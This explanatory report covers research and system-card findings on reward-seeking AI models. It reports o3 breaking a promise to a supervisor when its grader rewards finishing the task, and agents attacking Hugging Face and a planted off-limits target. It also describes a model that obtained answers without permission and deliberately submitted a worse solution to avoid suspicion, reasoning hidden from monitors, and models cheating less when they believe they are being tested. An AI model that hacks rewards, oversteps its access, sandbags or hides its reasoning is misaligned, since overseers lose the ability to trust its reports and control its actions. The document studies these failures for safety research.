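The logit is the logarithm of the odds. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader against the other party.

The documents need to describe two parties whose wishes conflict. In early trials, they described only one party's wishes, and the models attributed those wishes to other parties too. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured one coding style and concluded that the leadership favoured it too.

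Over the course of o3's reinforcement learning, the average preference for the grader's style rose across 14 coding evaluations. Preferences between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The researchers then tested something more serious than style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

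| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

In each case, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late snapshot's honesty therefore depended almost entirely on which of the two the grader was supposed to reward. Its 87 per cent was also close to its rate before it read any documents. The early snapshot broke promises less often after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies of a snapshot is therefore safer than comparing either with the original.

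Two further checks suggest that the method measures what it is meant to. Models that the researchers had trained to please one party showed the largest preference for that party on short programming tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, also describes tests on two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. The one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned hacking less thoroughly.

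The implications for RLAIF are less clear. The invented documents describe a grader for tasks with checkable answers, and the study doesn't compare training with an AI judge to training with coded checks. The increase during training also appeared on only some of the tasks, and all the o3 snapshots lacked the safety training that a released model receives. Still, the result suggests that if a developer adds a rubric rule that rewards honesty, a reward-seeking model may be honest only where it expects that rule to apply.

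### What system cards disclose

Developers release a system card with a new model to describe its tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they come up, and that changes to the grading during reinforcement learning contributed to better alignment. The card supports these claims mostly with tests of the finished model.

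One of these tests followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while working on difficult hacking problems. Each problem in the benchmark is solved by retrieving a hidden string. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted a second string, easier to reach but off limits, in the equipment that ran the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, made a substantial attack on the second string in 55.4 per cent of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 per cent of its attempts.

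OpenAI had not trained Astra on planted targets of this kind, so the result is some evidence that the effect of the penalties generalised beyond the training cases. In a milder test built after training, both models encountered a warning or an access restriction during a task. Sol looked for a way round it in 64 per cent of attempts and Astra in 19 per cent, so the effect did not generalise to every situation.

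The card also describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, in which Astra received about 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. A monitor assigned the flags by judging the models' written reasoning. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports that Astra can control its reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, so some of the decline may have come from Astra revealing less. If that were the whole explanation, the monitor would have to miss more than half of the misbehaviour it used to catch, so behaviour has probably improved too, but perhaps by less than 53 per cent.

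Anthropic has disclosed more about what happens inside its models during training, and Højmark and colleagues summarise several of its cards. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, this hidden awareness grew over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

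How common this is depends on the task. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the Fable 5 card, gives a rate of about 24 per cent in coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit, and says the model was actively exploiting the grader in about 6 per cent of episodes there. Anthropic's Mythos card describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. A validation judge that looked only for implausibly high scores would have missed this behaviour.

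In a statement on cybersecurity incidents in September 2026, Anthropic wrote that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward bad behaviour. Its card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, has separate sections on reward hacking during training and on reasoning about graders, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

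The same card reports how often the model's awareness of being tested shaped its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to trust a good result.

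*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment with suggestive results. The researcher gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. After the researcher added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7 per cent. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent.

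This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also showed that a quick check of a judge by hand can mislead. When peralice first skimmed the attempts that the grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong, because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked honest. A closer reading showed that the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code.
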